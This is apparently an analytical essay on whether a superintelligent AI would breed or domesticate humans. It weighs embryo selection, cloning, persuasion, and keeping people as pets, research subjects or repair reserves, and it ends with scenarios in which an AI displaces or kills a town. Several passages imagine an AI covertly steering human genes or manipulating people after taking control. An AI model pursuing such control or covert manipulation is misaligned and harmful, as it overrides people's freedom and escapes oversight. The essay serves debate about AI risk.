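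*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a much lower heritability of 0.14 for differences within families. This makes the standard deviation among embryos about 4 IQ points. The table shows the average gain in IQ points under both assumptions.

| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Heritability of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
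| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 |

A hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, because improvements on the best one so far become rarer and smaller. Both columns assume a score that captures all the relevant genetic variation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that using the best score available in 2016 to select from ten embryos would gain about 3 points. After it allowed for embryos that are abnormal, fail to implant or miscarry, the expected gain fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points in two groups of IVF patients.

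Scores have improved since then. In 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising clients a gain of more than 6 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* gives about the same figure as the maximum possible gain, and notes that one person's results on two IQ tests can differ by 8 points. Several American companies were selling polygenic embryo tests in 2025, including Nucleus Genomics, which charged $5,999. Nobody can yet check the predictions against adults' results, because the first child born after this kind of selection was born in mid-2020 and is now about six.

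Genetic scores predict some traits much better than others. A score from a 2022 study of 5.4 million people explains about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but much less in other groups. The best score for years of schooling explains 12 to 16 per cent, and it works less well among siblings because it partly reflects family background. Scores for temperament explain a few per cent at best. *Are we the Wolves now?* suggests that an AI might want smaller people who use fewer resources, or placid people who are easier to manage. It would have much better data for breeding people for size than for temperament.

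The essay also imagines the AI starting subtly, by introducing genetic changes under the guise of preventing disease. This would cost the AI little because parents would pay to raise the children. Suppose the software in fertility clinics secretly favoured placid embryos, using a score that explained 5 per cent of the variation in placidity. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would make a child about 0.24 standard deviations more placid. But IVF accounted for only about 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023, so the average American would become 0.006 standard deviations more placid per generation. At that rate, a shift of 3 standard deviations would take more than 400 generations.

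If every couple used IVF, the same shift would take 13 generations, or about 350 years. With a perfect score and a heritability of 0.4, it would take five generations, as fast as strict breeding, and the AI wouldn't have to stop anyone from having children. Embryo selection could therefore make domestication much less coercive and visible, but it would still take generations.

### Several generations in a dish

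Iterated embryo selection would save far more time. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It would repeat this until the genetic changes were large enough. None of the embryos in the early rounds would become a person. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes Shulman and Bostrom as saying that the eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less.

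Suppose the laboratory picks the best of ten embryos in each round for steady hands, again with a heritability of 0.4. With a perfect genetic score, each round gains about 0.7 standard deviations, the same as a generation of strict breeding. Five rounds would produce a shift of 3 standard deviations in two and a half years. If the score were half as accurate, the same shift would take nine rounds, or four and a half years. Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

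*Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies making eggs and sperm in the laboratory as the main technical obstacle. In 2016 a Japanese team grew mouse eggs from skin cells entirely in the laboratory and got pups from them. In 2023 researchers turned cells from male mice into eggs, and 630 embryos yielded seven pups.

Work on human cells is much less advanced. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and getting the nuclei to shed about half their chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the 82 developed for six days after fertilisation, and none of those embryos had normal chromosomes. The method uses up one donated egg for each new egg, so it wouldn't provide the large supply that repeated selection needs. By the end of 2025 nobody had reported a child from a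 lab-grown human egg or sperm.

Even with a good supply, the cells would need the right epigenetic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. The body resets these marks as it makes eggs and sperm. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey of methods its author thinks plausible within two decades, treats getting the marks right as a problem for the whole field. Shulman and Bostrom say that inbreeding would also be a problem unless a programme had many donors or used much of its selection to remove harmful recessive genes.

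Repeated selection also produces people unlike those the scores were based on. A score that predicts well among ordinary people may fail for someone with far more of the favoured variants than anyone has ever had. Some combinations could overshoot an optimum, so a child selected for extreme calm might turn out listless.

### Editing and cloning

Gene editing can introduce a variant that neither parent carries, so it doesn't depend on finding a good embryo. But an editor has to know which variant causes the effect, and for most complex traits researchers don't. Selection can use any marker that is usually inherited with a useful variant, just as a doctor can predict lung cancer from tobacco-stained fingers. Editing the marker wouldn't change the trait, just as washing the fingers wouldn't prevent the cancer.

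The number of edits is also a problem. For traits like schooling, a typical known variant shifts the outcome by roughly a hundredth of a standard deviation. If the same were true of steadiness, a shift of 3 standard deviations would require about 300 correct edits in a single embryo. Editing is much better suited to single-gene diseases.

The only known births after embryo editing are three children in China, including the twins whose birth He Jiankui announced in 2018. He tried to make them resistant to HIV, but the twins did not get the exact change he intended. A court sent him to prison for three years. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University found that cutting a gene in human embryos often made them lose part or all of a chromosome. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

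Editing the cells of living patients has gone better. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug that they and their colleagues had taken about six months to design for his mutation. The drug acts on his liver, so his children will not inherit the change.

Cloning requires no knowledge of what any gene does. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that copying the best donor in the world could raise a trait by 3 to 4 standard deviations at once. The gain would be smaller for a less heritable trait. The steadiest of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average, and with a heritability of 0.4, their clones would average about 2.5 above. Three generations of strict breeding would still achieve less. The AI would also know that the genes can produce a working adult, because they already produced the donor. Chinese scientists cloned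 two macaques in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a human.

### Artificial wombs

With artificial wombs, the women chosen in strict breeding would not have to bear twenty children each, and an AI could raise a large generation from a few chosen embryos. Artificial wombs would not shorten gestation, which depends on how fast a fetus develops.

Current devices can replace the womb for only parts of a pregnancy. In 2017 doctors in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks. The lambs were about as developed as human fetuses at 23 or 24 weeks. Researchers have also grown human embryos in dishes for about the first two weeks of development. Nobody can support a human outside the body for the roughly twenty weeks in between, and by the end of 2025 no hospital had reported using an artificial womb for a human baby. An AI could use surrogate mothers,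 paid or forced, so a lack of artificial wombs would limit the size of a programme more than its speed.

### From design to a tested adult

A superintelligence might solve in a few years problems that would take human biologists decades, so the table assumes that every genetic tool already works perfectly. It allows 18 years for growing up and one year for training and a trial on the pumps.

| Method | Making the embryo | Pregnancy | Growing up | Training and trial | Total |
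|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or cloning | 6 months | 9 months | 18 years | 1 year | About 20 years |
| Five rounds of iterated selection | 2.5 years | 9 months | 18 years | 1 year | About 22 years |

These totals are far below 135 years, so the objection in *Are we the Wolves now?* largely defeats the claim that domestication would take many generations. Nearly all of the remaining time is childhood, which none of the tools shortens. An AI could save a few years by putting people to work at 14. It might also try to make children grow up faster, but that would be a much bigger redesign than giving them steadier hands, and nobody could be sure how it would affect their minds until some of them had grown up.

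Early tests would help a little. An AI could measure a child's grip at five and reaction to frustration at ten. But temperament in early childhood only weakly predicts adult temperament, and some faults might appear late, such as a mental illness that usually begins around age 20. If the first technicians turned out calm but careless, a corrected generation would take about another 20 years. The AI could raise a hundred different designs at once to learn more from each attempt, but the results would take just as long.

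Companies can revise machines much faster. The robot maker Figure introduced its second humanoid in August 2024 and its third in October 2025. At that pace, it would introduce about 19 models in 22 years. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 4 in May 2025, with two versions in between. At that pace, software would go through more than 50 versions in the same 22 years. Some of those releases might be minor, but engineers can test each one within days and send a correction to every copy in use. An AI that found a fault in its engineered humans could correct the genes of only those not yet born.

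Genetic tools make it cheaper to change people but hardly reduce the much larger cost of raising them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that iterated selection might cost between $1 million and $100 million. Even the higher figure comes to only $1,000 per child if 100,000 children grow from the resulting embryos, while raising and teaching each child costs about $436,000 at American prices.

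To make domestication worthwhile, genetic tools would have to produce people the AI could not find among the living. About 11 million of the eight billion people alive are already at least 3 standard deviations above average in a given trait, so the AI would not need genetic tools to get them. Combinations are much rarer. If the AI wanted people that far above average in both steadiness and placidity, and the two were unrelated, it would find about 15,000. If it added a third unrelated trait, perhaps night vision, it would find about 20. Iterated selection could produce thousands of them, but it would take about eight rounds because the gain in each trait is smaller when selecting for three. An AI that needed large numbers of such people and could wait more than 20 years for them would have a reason to use genetic tools.

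### Would the same skill produce something better?

An AI good enough at genetics to domesticate humans might have better options. It could design a new animal for the pumps, grow only the tissue it needed, or build a machine. On this view, better genetic tools don't make domesticating humans more attractive, because they make the alternatives easier too.

This doesn't follow for newly designed animals. Someone choosing among human embryos only needs to know which markers go with which traits, and starts from a body that already has hands, can learn a language and heals its own cuts. Designing a new animal requires knowing what the genes do, which is much harder. In 2016 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory, and they did not know what 149 of those genes did.

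Altering an existing species would be easier than starting from nothing, and for work that takes both nimble hands and understanding, humans are probably the easiest species to start from. Capuchin monkeys have nimble hands and grow up faster than humans, and an American charity used to train them to fetch things and turn pages for disabled people. But a capuchin that could read a wiring diagram would differ from other capuchins far more than a very steady human differs from an average one.

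Raising a whole person to get a single biological function is usually wasteful. Bacteria make human insulin without a human body, and part of what brains do might also be possible without one. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling a device with several hundred thousand living human neurons on a chip for about $35,000. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and nobody has shown that the device can do economically useful work. But if an AI wanted neurons because they use little energy, it would have reason to try growing them on their own instead of spending 18 years raising whole people.

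Better genetic tools don't do much for robots either, since learning to grow human eggs in a laboratory doesn't help anyone build a cheap motor. The better reason to expect good robots is the superintelligence's own skill at engineering. It would also learn faster from robots than from humans, because an engineer can change a robot's wrist, run it for a week and change it again, whereas it takes about 20 years to see how a new human genome works in an adult.

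A superintelligence might avoid that wait by predicting from a genome what the adult would be like. If it could do this for any genome, it would understand development well enough to design other organisms, and the original reply would be right about animals too. But if it could only predict the effects of small changes within the human range, and could not invent a new species, modified humans could be its best living workers. They would still take nearly 19 years to produce, and would have to compete with whatever machines it had built by then.

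### Changing people who are already alive

An AI that wanted steadier or calmer humans could get some of the effect without changing anyone's genes. Beta blockers, a common type of heart drug, reduce trembling within an hour or two, and some musicians take them before performing. Breeding would take generations to improve steadiness, though the drugs would not turn a clumsy person into a skilled technician.

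Temperament can also change within months. In 2017 Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 207 studies of people who had received therapy or other treatments, mostly for psychological problems. Emotional stability increased by about 0.57 standard deviations after an average of 24 weeks, which is close to the 0.7 that strict breeding would gain in a generation. The 0.57 figure somewhat overstates therapy's effect, because many of the patients began at a low point and some would have recovered anyway. Repeating therapy indefinitely also would not keep producing the same gain.

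Changing what people believe can take minutes. In an experiment published in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model was giving them evidence against a false belief, which may be easier than persuading people to serve an AI. But a superintelligence would be much better at persuasion, and it could also pay people. It could train an adult as an electrician in the four or five years that a US apprenticeship usually takes, which is about a quarter of the time needed to raise a child to adulthood.

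*Are we the Wolves now?* describes a calm and cooperative population as a possible aim of breeding, but people can be calm and cooperative for reasons largely unrelated to their genes. The argument's fourth premise, that altering humans directly would be better than breeding them, is therefore more plausible if "altering" includes drugs, training and persuasion as well as genetic engineering.

The one advantage genetic changes have over all of these is that children inherit them. An AI that expected to depend on humans for a thousand years might prefer to change their temperament once instead of treating every new person. This would save less work than it seems to, because the AI would still have to teach each generation skills such as how to repair a pump.

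## If an AI wanted humans themselves, as pets, subjects or a reserve

The comparison between humans and machines assumes that an AI wants the work humans do. A repair robot can replace a technician because the AI wants working pumps and doesn't care who fixes them. But people kept dogs, cats and some horses after their work was no longer needed because they liked having them, and an AI might conceivably like having humans. The cost argument would then apply only if something else could satisfy the AI just as well.

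### Minsky's remark about pets

The idea that machines might keep people as pets goes back at least to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, describes a worry at Minsky's laboratory that a computer running a country's economy or nuclear defences might put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky said that people might never regain control from such computers and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, adding, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

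Minsky gave no reason why a computer would want pets. The article also quotes him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him on this.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even Minsky's lucky outcome would be a disaster. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices without having to consider their interests, even if that power is never used. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house but can end that at any time. Sparrow concludes that people would still be unfree under a benevolent superintelligence, since they could not overrule it if it changed its mind.

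Sparrow doubts that engineers could prevent a superintelligence from ever wanting to harm people. He also thinks such a limit would be risky, because the AI's fixed idea of human interests might be wrong.

This argument applies to any superintelligence with enough power, including one that ignores people, so it gives no reason to expect an AI to keep pets. But breeding would make one of Sparrow's tests for unfreedom unreliable. Pettit suggests checking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, which works only if they have an accurate sense of where they stand. Humans whom an AI had bred for contentment would not fear it, so they would pass the test even though, by Sparrow's account, they would be just as unfree.

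An online discussion, *If you're not supposed to end up as a pet*, questions whether people would much mind being kept as pets. People who rebelled against Genghis Khan were unlikely to leave descendants, so evolution may have favoured those who could tolerate a powerful master. This is only a guess, but if it is right, an AI would have less need to breed people for contentment.

### Wanting company and wanting humans

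*Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones, 2026), a Gresham College lecture, compares possible futures under AI with the lives of various pets, starting with Jones's own dogs, Molly and Pippa, who have good food and healthcare and do no work. What could replace them depends on what Jones wants. A good enough robot might be able to give him a cheerful greeting when he comes home. If he wants dogs, he could not replace them with a robot, but he might with other dogs, perhaps better-mannered ones. If he wants Molly and Pippa in particular, nothing can replace them.

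Suppose an AI wanted human company for conversation, affection and the occasional surprise. Humans would be rather poor at providing these to a superintelligence, if only because they are slow. A 2019 study of 17 languages found that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second, so an AI would wait a very long time, by a computer's standards, for the end of a sentence. It could design companions that kept up with it and shared its interests. Breeding could not make humans think a million times faster, even if it made them friendlier. For company of this kind, the third premise, that a superintelligence would have better sources than humans, seems likely to hold.

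Existing robot pets are too crude to test this. Sony sold about 150,000 of its first Aibo robot dogs between 1999 and 2006, with no obvious effect on demand for real dogs. When Sony stopped repairing them, some Japanese owners took theirs to a temple for a funeral. Those owners were evidently too attached to their own robots to see a newer model as a replacement.

If the AI wanted humans themselves, no machine or other companion could replace them. Domestication looks most plausible in this case, because people who want animals for their own sake often breed them intensively. Most modern dog breeds took shape in the nineteenth century, when British owners began to judge dogs at shows by their looks. Some later breeders produced pugs with faces so flat that many of the dogs struggle to breathe. An AI that was fond of humans might want them smaller, prettier or more affectionate, and it could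 wait for breeding to produce these traits because robots would be no substitute. It would still have a reason to prefer gene editing or cloning, which are faster.

People don't always selectively breed the animals they are fond of, though. Most pet cats belong to no particular breed, and owners in rich countries neuter most of them. The biologist John Bradshaw has suggested that neutering could slowly make cats less friendly, since it leaves more of the breeding to strays. An AI that kept humans as casually as most people keep cats might not breed them for any particular trait.

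### Yudkowsky and Soares on symmetry

People sometimes hope that an AI would keep humans because they happen to suit its tastes. An AI that loved art would keep artists, and one that loved truth would keep people who discover truths. (Elon Musk's company xAI has said it wants to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, partly for this reason.) Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this hope in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, using the example of an AI that likes symmetry. Such an AI might seem to have a reason to keep humans, because human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make a lot of wheels.

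1. The AI could rearrange the atoms in people and their factories into things that are much more symmetrical, so it would make those instead.
2. Suppose its idea of symmetry is so odd that it prizes humans above everything else. The people now alive are still not the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical person, or to engineer improved ones.
3. Letting these humans run around costs more than storing them in a small space, and the AI could spend the savings on more humans. They would probably live in something like a farm.

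The taste for symmetry gives the AI no reason to treat anyone well. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would have such a reason only if it cared about people's welfare directly.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans kept by an AI to hens. Egg companies keep hens because people have no more efficient way to make eggs, but they keep them in whatever conditions yield the cheapest eggs. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster than those of a thousand years ago, and meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens, and a preference for cheap eggs would never produce it. Cattle farmers often have a closer relationship with their animals, but they still decide which bull mates with which cow because their future profits depend on it. Several companies are now trying to make beef without cows, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect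 many fewer cows if they succeed.

These comparisons support the second and third steps well. The evidence for the first is weaker, because cultivated meat has so far had no visible effect on the number of farm animals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to succeed where people have struggled, because it would be much better at rearranging atoms.

The second and third steps describe a kind of domestication. The AI chooses which human traits the next generation will have, then raises that generation in an environment it has built. Cloning the single best person is the strictest form of selective breeding. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that people alive today would not be the best "domesticated" producers of truths. Their argument is therefore much stronger against keeping free humans, which every step counts against, than against breeding humans, which only the first step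 rules out. If the first step failed, the argument would imply that the AI would keep humans as livestock.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this without changing their main conclusion. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say that scenarios in which humans survive are niche and far less likely than extinction.

Cloning would work badly in the symmetry example, because small differences between the left and right sides of a body mostly come from accidents of development. Reviews of studies, mostly on animals, estimate the heritability of these differences at between 0.03 and 0.19. With a heritability of 0.03, clones of the most symmetrical person alive would be only about 0.2 standard deviations more symmetrical than average. The AI would have to control embryos' development as well as their genes. But symmetry stands in for any taste the AI might have, so this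 problem doesn't affect the argument much.

A more serious limit is that the third step assumes the AI always wants more. An egg company wants as many eggs as it can sell, but an AI might be satisfied with a few thousand symmetrical humans, as a museum may want one good example of each Roman coin. It would then save very little by packing them tightly. Still, an AI that saw no value in their freedom would have no reason to give up even that small saving.

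### People who already exist

The argument from symmetry works against any preference for a quality that other things could have to a higher degree, but its first two steps fail against a preference about particular people. If an AI wants the people who are alive on a certain day to go on living, a perfectly symmetrical sculpture would not satisfy that preference. Neither would a clone, because a clone of someone is another person.

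The third step still applies, since the AI could keep everyone alive in storage unless it also cared how they live, for example by wanting them to live as they choose. Such an AI would have a reason not to breed them, because most people want to choose their own partners. If it cared only about people alive on that day, it would have no reason to produce more people.

Preferences of this kind are common among humans. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that if something valuable already exists, we have a reason to keep it even when we could replace it with something slightly better. Most parents would not exchange their child for a more talented one. So the disagreement is about whether an AI would have such a preference, and what form it would take.

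Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They point out that one preference interferes with another. Even people who want to preserve nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. They then list ways in which an AI could care slightly about "free people getting what they want" and still do something awful:

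- It could grant every wish, so that humanity ends the first time someone wishes for that.
- It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It could digitise everyone's brain to save matter, and leave the first person who mastered the simulated world to rule it for ever.
- It could let humanity change, but nudge the changes towards its own odd tastes.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples show many ways a vague concern for people could go wrong, but not how likely any of them is. If the edits or nudges were heritable, humans would be domesticated by an AI that wanted, in its own way, to preserve humanity.

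*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful, at least about survival. It suggests that AIs might keep humanity going if they endorsed human welfare even slightly, because doing so would take few resources. It notes that the species now at risk of extinction are those that are costly to preserve. For a very large AI, the resources needed could be a tiny share of its total. The Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest would give up less than a billionth of its energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight. But this makes survival more likely only if the AI already cares a little about people.

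### Humans as research subjects

An AI might keep humans to study them. It might want to know how a species that builds AIs tends to behave, perhaps because it expected to meet another one, or it might be curious about its own origins. Records and simulations are the obvious substitutes for live subjects, and an AI would have plenty of both. People have already produced billions of messages, videos, medical files and genomes.

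Minsky told Discover that the only way to test a theory of something as complicated as the mind is to simulate it and see what it does. He also complained that researchers often fail to report what their simulations didn't do. A simulation shows what a theory implies, but someone still has to compare the result with real people. Existing records can serve for this comparison, but real people would be better for questions about something nobody has recorded, such as how a society changes over ten generations on Mars.

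Real people might also need less power than a simulation when the answer depends on fine biological detail. A simulation that had to follow individual molecules could easily need far more than the 100 watts or so that a human body uses. But real people can't be sped up, so ten generations take about 270 years.

Keeping some humans could also help the AI answer questions it had not thought of yet. Nineteenth-century museums that kept the skins of quaggas, a kind of zebra, could not have known that scientists would recover DNA from one in 1984, a century after the last quagga died. This example supports keeping samples at least as much as keeping live animals. But skins do not preserve behaviour, and brain scans might not preserve everything about people.

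An AI would not need many people to study humans. If it measured 10,000 randomly chosen people, its estimate of the average for almost any trait would typically be off by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. Measuring the other eight billion would improve that estimate very little, although studying rare traits or whole societies would take more people.

Whether breeding would help depends on the research. Scientists who experiment on mice often want animals that are genetically almost identical, so that any difference in the result comes from the treatment. They produce these mice by mating brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations. In humans this would take over 500 years, and many of the families would probably die out from inbreeding. Cloning would provide genetically identical subjects in one generation.

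An AI that wanted to know what humans are normally like would have a reason not to breed them or keep them in captivity. In 2016, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that adult laboratory mice have immune systems more like those of newborn babies than those of adult humans, because the mice live in such clean conditions. Housing them with pet shop mice made their immune systems more like an adult human's. Humans kept in a laboratory would presumably become unusual too, in different ways. The best subjects for this kind of study would be people who lived ordinary lives and didn't know they were being watched.

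### Caretakers in case the machines fail

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI might also keep humans to repair it. A solar flare, an electromagnetic pulse or a fault that spread everywhere might disable its computers and robots but leave people unharmed. Because people are good at improvising, a small population could then get the system running again. The AI would keep these people comfortable so that they had less reason to rebel, and would strictly limit how many children they had.

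The essayist A. Nobody doesn't think this is likely. Nobody concedes that an AI could almost certainly design machines to do the job, often better than humans would, and that even a small risk of rebellion might be more than the AI would accept. A commenter on the essay similarly objects that sealed machines with plenty of spares would be more dependable than a human society.

The strength of that objection depends on whether the spares would fail at the same time as everything else. Suppose an AI's main systems have a one in 1,000 chance of failing completely in a given century, and so does its backup. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if 1% of the main systems' failures have a cause that also destroys the backup, the chance rises to about one in 91,000. Most of the risk then comes from shared causes, so a backup very different from the main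 systems would be valuable.

Engineers can build backups that differ from each other. The American space shuttle carried four computers running the same software and a fifth running a program from another company. But different designs often share mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, written separately by students, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. A superintelligence that designed all its own backups might have this problem too. Humans would be less likely to share its mistakes, because it didn't design them.

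Even so, humans would be useful only for a narrow range of repairs, those that need improvisation but no more knowledge than people can have. A crude machine in a deep vault could probably handle a repair as simple as closing a switch and following a manual, and human caretakers could not rebuild technology that no human understood.

The caretakers would also need to survive without the AI. In A. Nobody's version, the AI is their only source of food and security, which gives them a strong motive to repair it. But if it supplied all their food, a disaster that disabled it would also cut off their food, and the reserve would no longer be independent. The AI would do better to keep people who could farm for themselves. A good reserve could not be "domestic" in Lord and colleagues' sense, because it would have to be able to sustain itself outside the AI's niche.

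Breeding humans for obedience could also spoil the reserve by making them worse at solving problems. The essayist A. Nobody warns that engineering people to be obedient might do this, but later in the same essay imagines people "genetically designed for their roles". Dogs provide a little evidence for the warning. In 2015 the animal behaviour researcher Monique Udell gave dogs and human-raised wolves a box of food that they could open with some persistence. Without encouragement, about 80 per cent of the wolves opened it, compared with about 5 per cent of the dogs. Some of this difference may come from training, since owners teach dogs not to help themselves to food.

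An AI might breed obedient caretakers without intending to. A. Nobody suggests allowing children as a reward for loyal service. If the most loyal half of the population had all the children, and loyalty had a heritability of 0.4, each generation would be about 0.32 standard deviations more loyal than the last. After ten generations, the average would have risen by about 3 standard deviations. An AI that wanted its caretakers to keep thinking for themselves would do better to choose parents by lottery, which A. Nobody also mentions.

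A reserve could be very small. Zoos often aim to keep 90 per cent of a population's genetic diversity for 100 years. A population loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its diversity in each generation, where N is its effective population size. With human generations of 26.9 years, an effective size of 18 would meet the zoos' target. Keeping 90 per cent for 1,000 years would require an effective size of about 180, and for 10,000 years about 1,800. The number of living people would have to be several times larger than the effective size, but still tiny next to eight billion.

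### Breeding that tries to change nothing

Zoos want to keep endangered species as they are, so that the animals can eventually live in the wild again. Conservation breeders therefore try to make the selection differential in the breeder's equation zero by having every pair leave the same number of young, whereas farmers make it as large as possible by letting only the best animals breed. When families are the same size, selection can act only on differences between siblings, which roughly halves the rate at which the population adapts to captivity. Long generations also limit change, because the population goes through fewer of them.

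Adaptation can happen quickly if they don't take such care. In 2007 Hitoshi Araki and colleagues reported that steelhead trout from an Oregon hatchery lost about 40 per cent of their reproductive success in the wild with each generation in captivity. A later study of the same river found that first-generation hatchery fish left nearly twice as many adult offspring as wild fish when both bred in the hatchery. The fish had become better suited to the hatchery after a single generation, although its purpose was to support the wild run. Humans would probably change more slowly, since a trout lays thousands of eggs and most of the young die, so selection has more to act on.

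Conservationists also try to prevent tameness, the trait Belyaev wanted in his foxes. Keepers of California condors have fed chicks with hand puppets shaped like adult condors so that the chicks would not become attached to people.

In conservation, even cloning is used to add genetic variety. All the black-footed ferrets in the breeding programme once descended from the same seven animals. In 2020 scientists cloned a ferret from cells frozen since 1988, because her genes included variants the living population had lost. A conservationist would clone the human most unlike the rest, rather than clone the best one over and over as the AI that loved symmetry would.

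An AI that valued the human species as it is would therefore have a reason not to domesticate it. It would avoid selecting people for docility or any other trait, and would try not to keep them in surroundings that favoured some inherited traits over others. With eight billion people alive, it would not need a breeding programme. It would preserve the species better by leaving people in their own towns and families than by keeping them in a zoo.

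However, "as it is" can mean different things. Human populations keep evolving, and an AI that wanted to stop this would have to control who had children, as breeders of rare farm animals do when they reject any calf that doesn't meet the breed standard. Or the AI might think the species would be better without some of its traits, as people think about mosquitoes.

Valuing a species also gives its individual members little protection. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because the European breeding programme already had enough animals with genes like his.

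## Leaving humans aside, and domestication that nobody plans

Conservationists monitor the animals they leave in the wild, but more often people leave animals alone because they never think about them. An AI with no use for human labour and no fondness for humans might treat people the same way. Whether people would survive this neglect depends partly on how much the AI would have to give up for them to live.

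### What it would cost to leave people alone

An AI that left people alone would have to give up the land and materials they use. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, roughly a third of the Earth's land. Solar panels over the same area could generate about 1,900 terawatts on average, nearly a hundred times the power that people now get from all sources. That would be a large sacrifice for an AI confined to the Earth, but only about five trillionths of the power available to one that captured all of the sun's light. Everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes, or about 4 parts in 100 million of the Earth's crust, although refined steel and copper are much easier to use than ore.

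Van Belle argues that an AI would have little reason to mind this cost. A superintelligence would mainly need computing equipment and energy, which it could get by automated means elsewhere, and in the long run probably more easily in space. Slavery would be a poor source of labour because robots are cheaper and more reliable, and if an AI did want something from people, it could use subtler methods such as "happy pills" or manipulation. Keeping people happy would take very few of a sufficiently advanced AI's resources. Van Belle adds that even selfish humans set aside large areas of land for conservation.

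That comparison is weaker than it looks. Governments protect about 17 per cent of the world's land. But in 2009 Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found that most countries' protected areas were biased towards high, steep or remote places, where there is less pressure to farm or build. Reserves also exist largely because some people care about wildlife and have persuaded or paid others to protect it.

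Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2024 essay about the Earth's tiny share of the sun's light. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same share of that is $77. Nobody can get $77 out of Arnault just by pointing out that he wouldn't miss it. An agent has no reason to give up even a tiny amount if it gets nothing it values in return. This is consistent with the pledge of 200 million euros that Arnault's family and company made to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, presumably because they cared about the cathedral or their reputation.

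Van Belle and Yudkowsky therefore mostly agree about how much a superintelligence would give up by leaving humans alone, and disagree about its motive for doing so. Van Belle does suggest one motive that requires no affection for humans. An AI might treat humans well in the hope that its own, more capable successor would treat it well in turn. Van Belle calls this principle "recurprocity" and has high confidence in it. But an AI that designed its successor could simply make that successor kind to older AIs, and an AI that didn't design its successor would have no obvious way to make its own good behaviour influence how the successor treated it. Van Belle is equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs first, and has low confidence that minds become more moral as they become more conscious.

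People who are left alone would use land and energy, and they could also sabotage equipment or build a second superintelligence with different goals. Van Belle sees no obvious reason for a sane AI to kill sentient beings unless they are a real threat to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be a threat, because a species that has built one superintelligence can build another. Expanding into space would not reduce this threat the way it would reduce the AI's need for the land people use. An AI could deal with the danger without killing anyone, for example by taking control of every chip factory, but it would then be policing people rather than ignoring them.

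*The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an essay from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that attacking people would be more dangerous for an AI than leaving them alone. Millions would fight back by destroying computers and networks, or retreat to islands and mountains to wage guerrilla war. Even if the AI won, it would have nobody left to maintain it when, for example, squirrels chewed through its cables. This is a good reason for restraint while the AI depends on people for repairs, but a much weaker one once robots can do them. A superintelligence might also be able to disable any resistance before it began.

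### Three towns beside a power station

Suppose three superintelligences each run a large power station next to a town. All three use robots for repairs, and none breeds humans. The first fences off its site and ignores the town. The second keeps expanding until it has taken the river for cooling and the fields for solar panels, and most of the townspeople leave or die. The third concludes that the town's engineers might someday build a rival, and kills everybody.

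All four premises of the argument against breeding could be true of each of these AIs. The towns fare differently because the AIs differ in how much they expand, how much they fear people and whether they care about them. Knowing that breeding humans is a poor use of resources therefore doesn't help predict whether an AI would tolerate, displace or exterminate them. If anything, it means an AI might have one less reason to keep them alive. Van Belle lists seven scenarios adapted from the physicist Max Tegmark, which range from peaceful coexistence to conquest, and none depends on the AI needing human labour.

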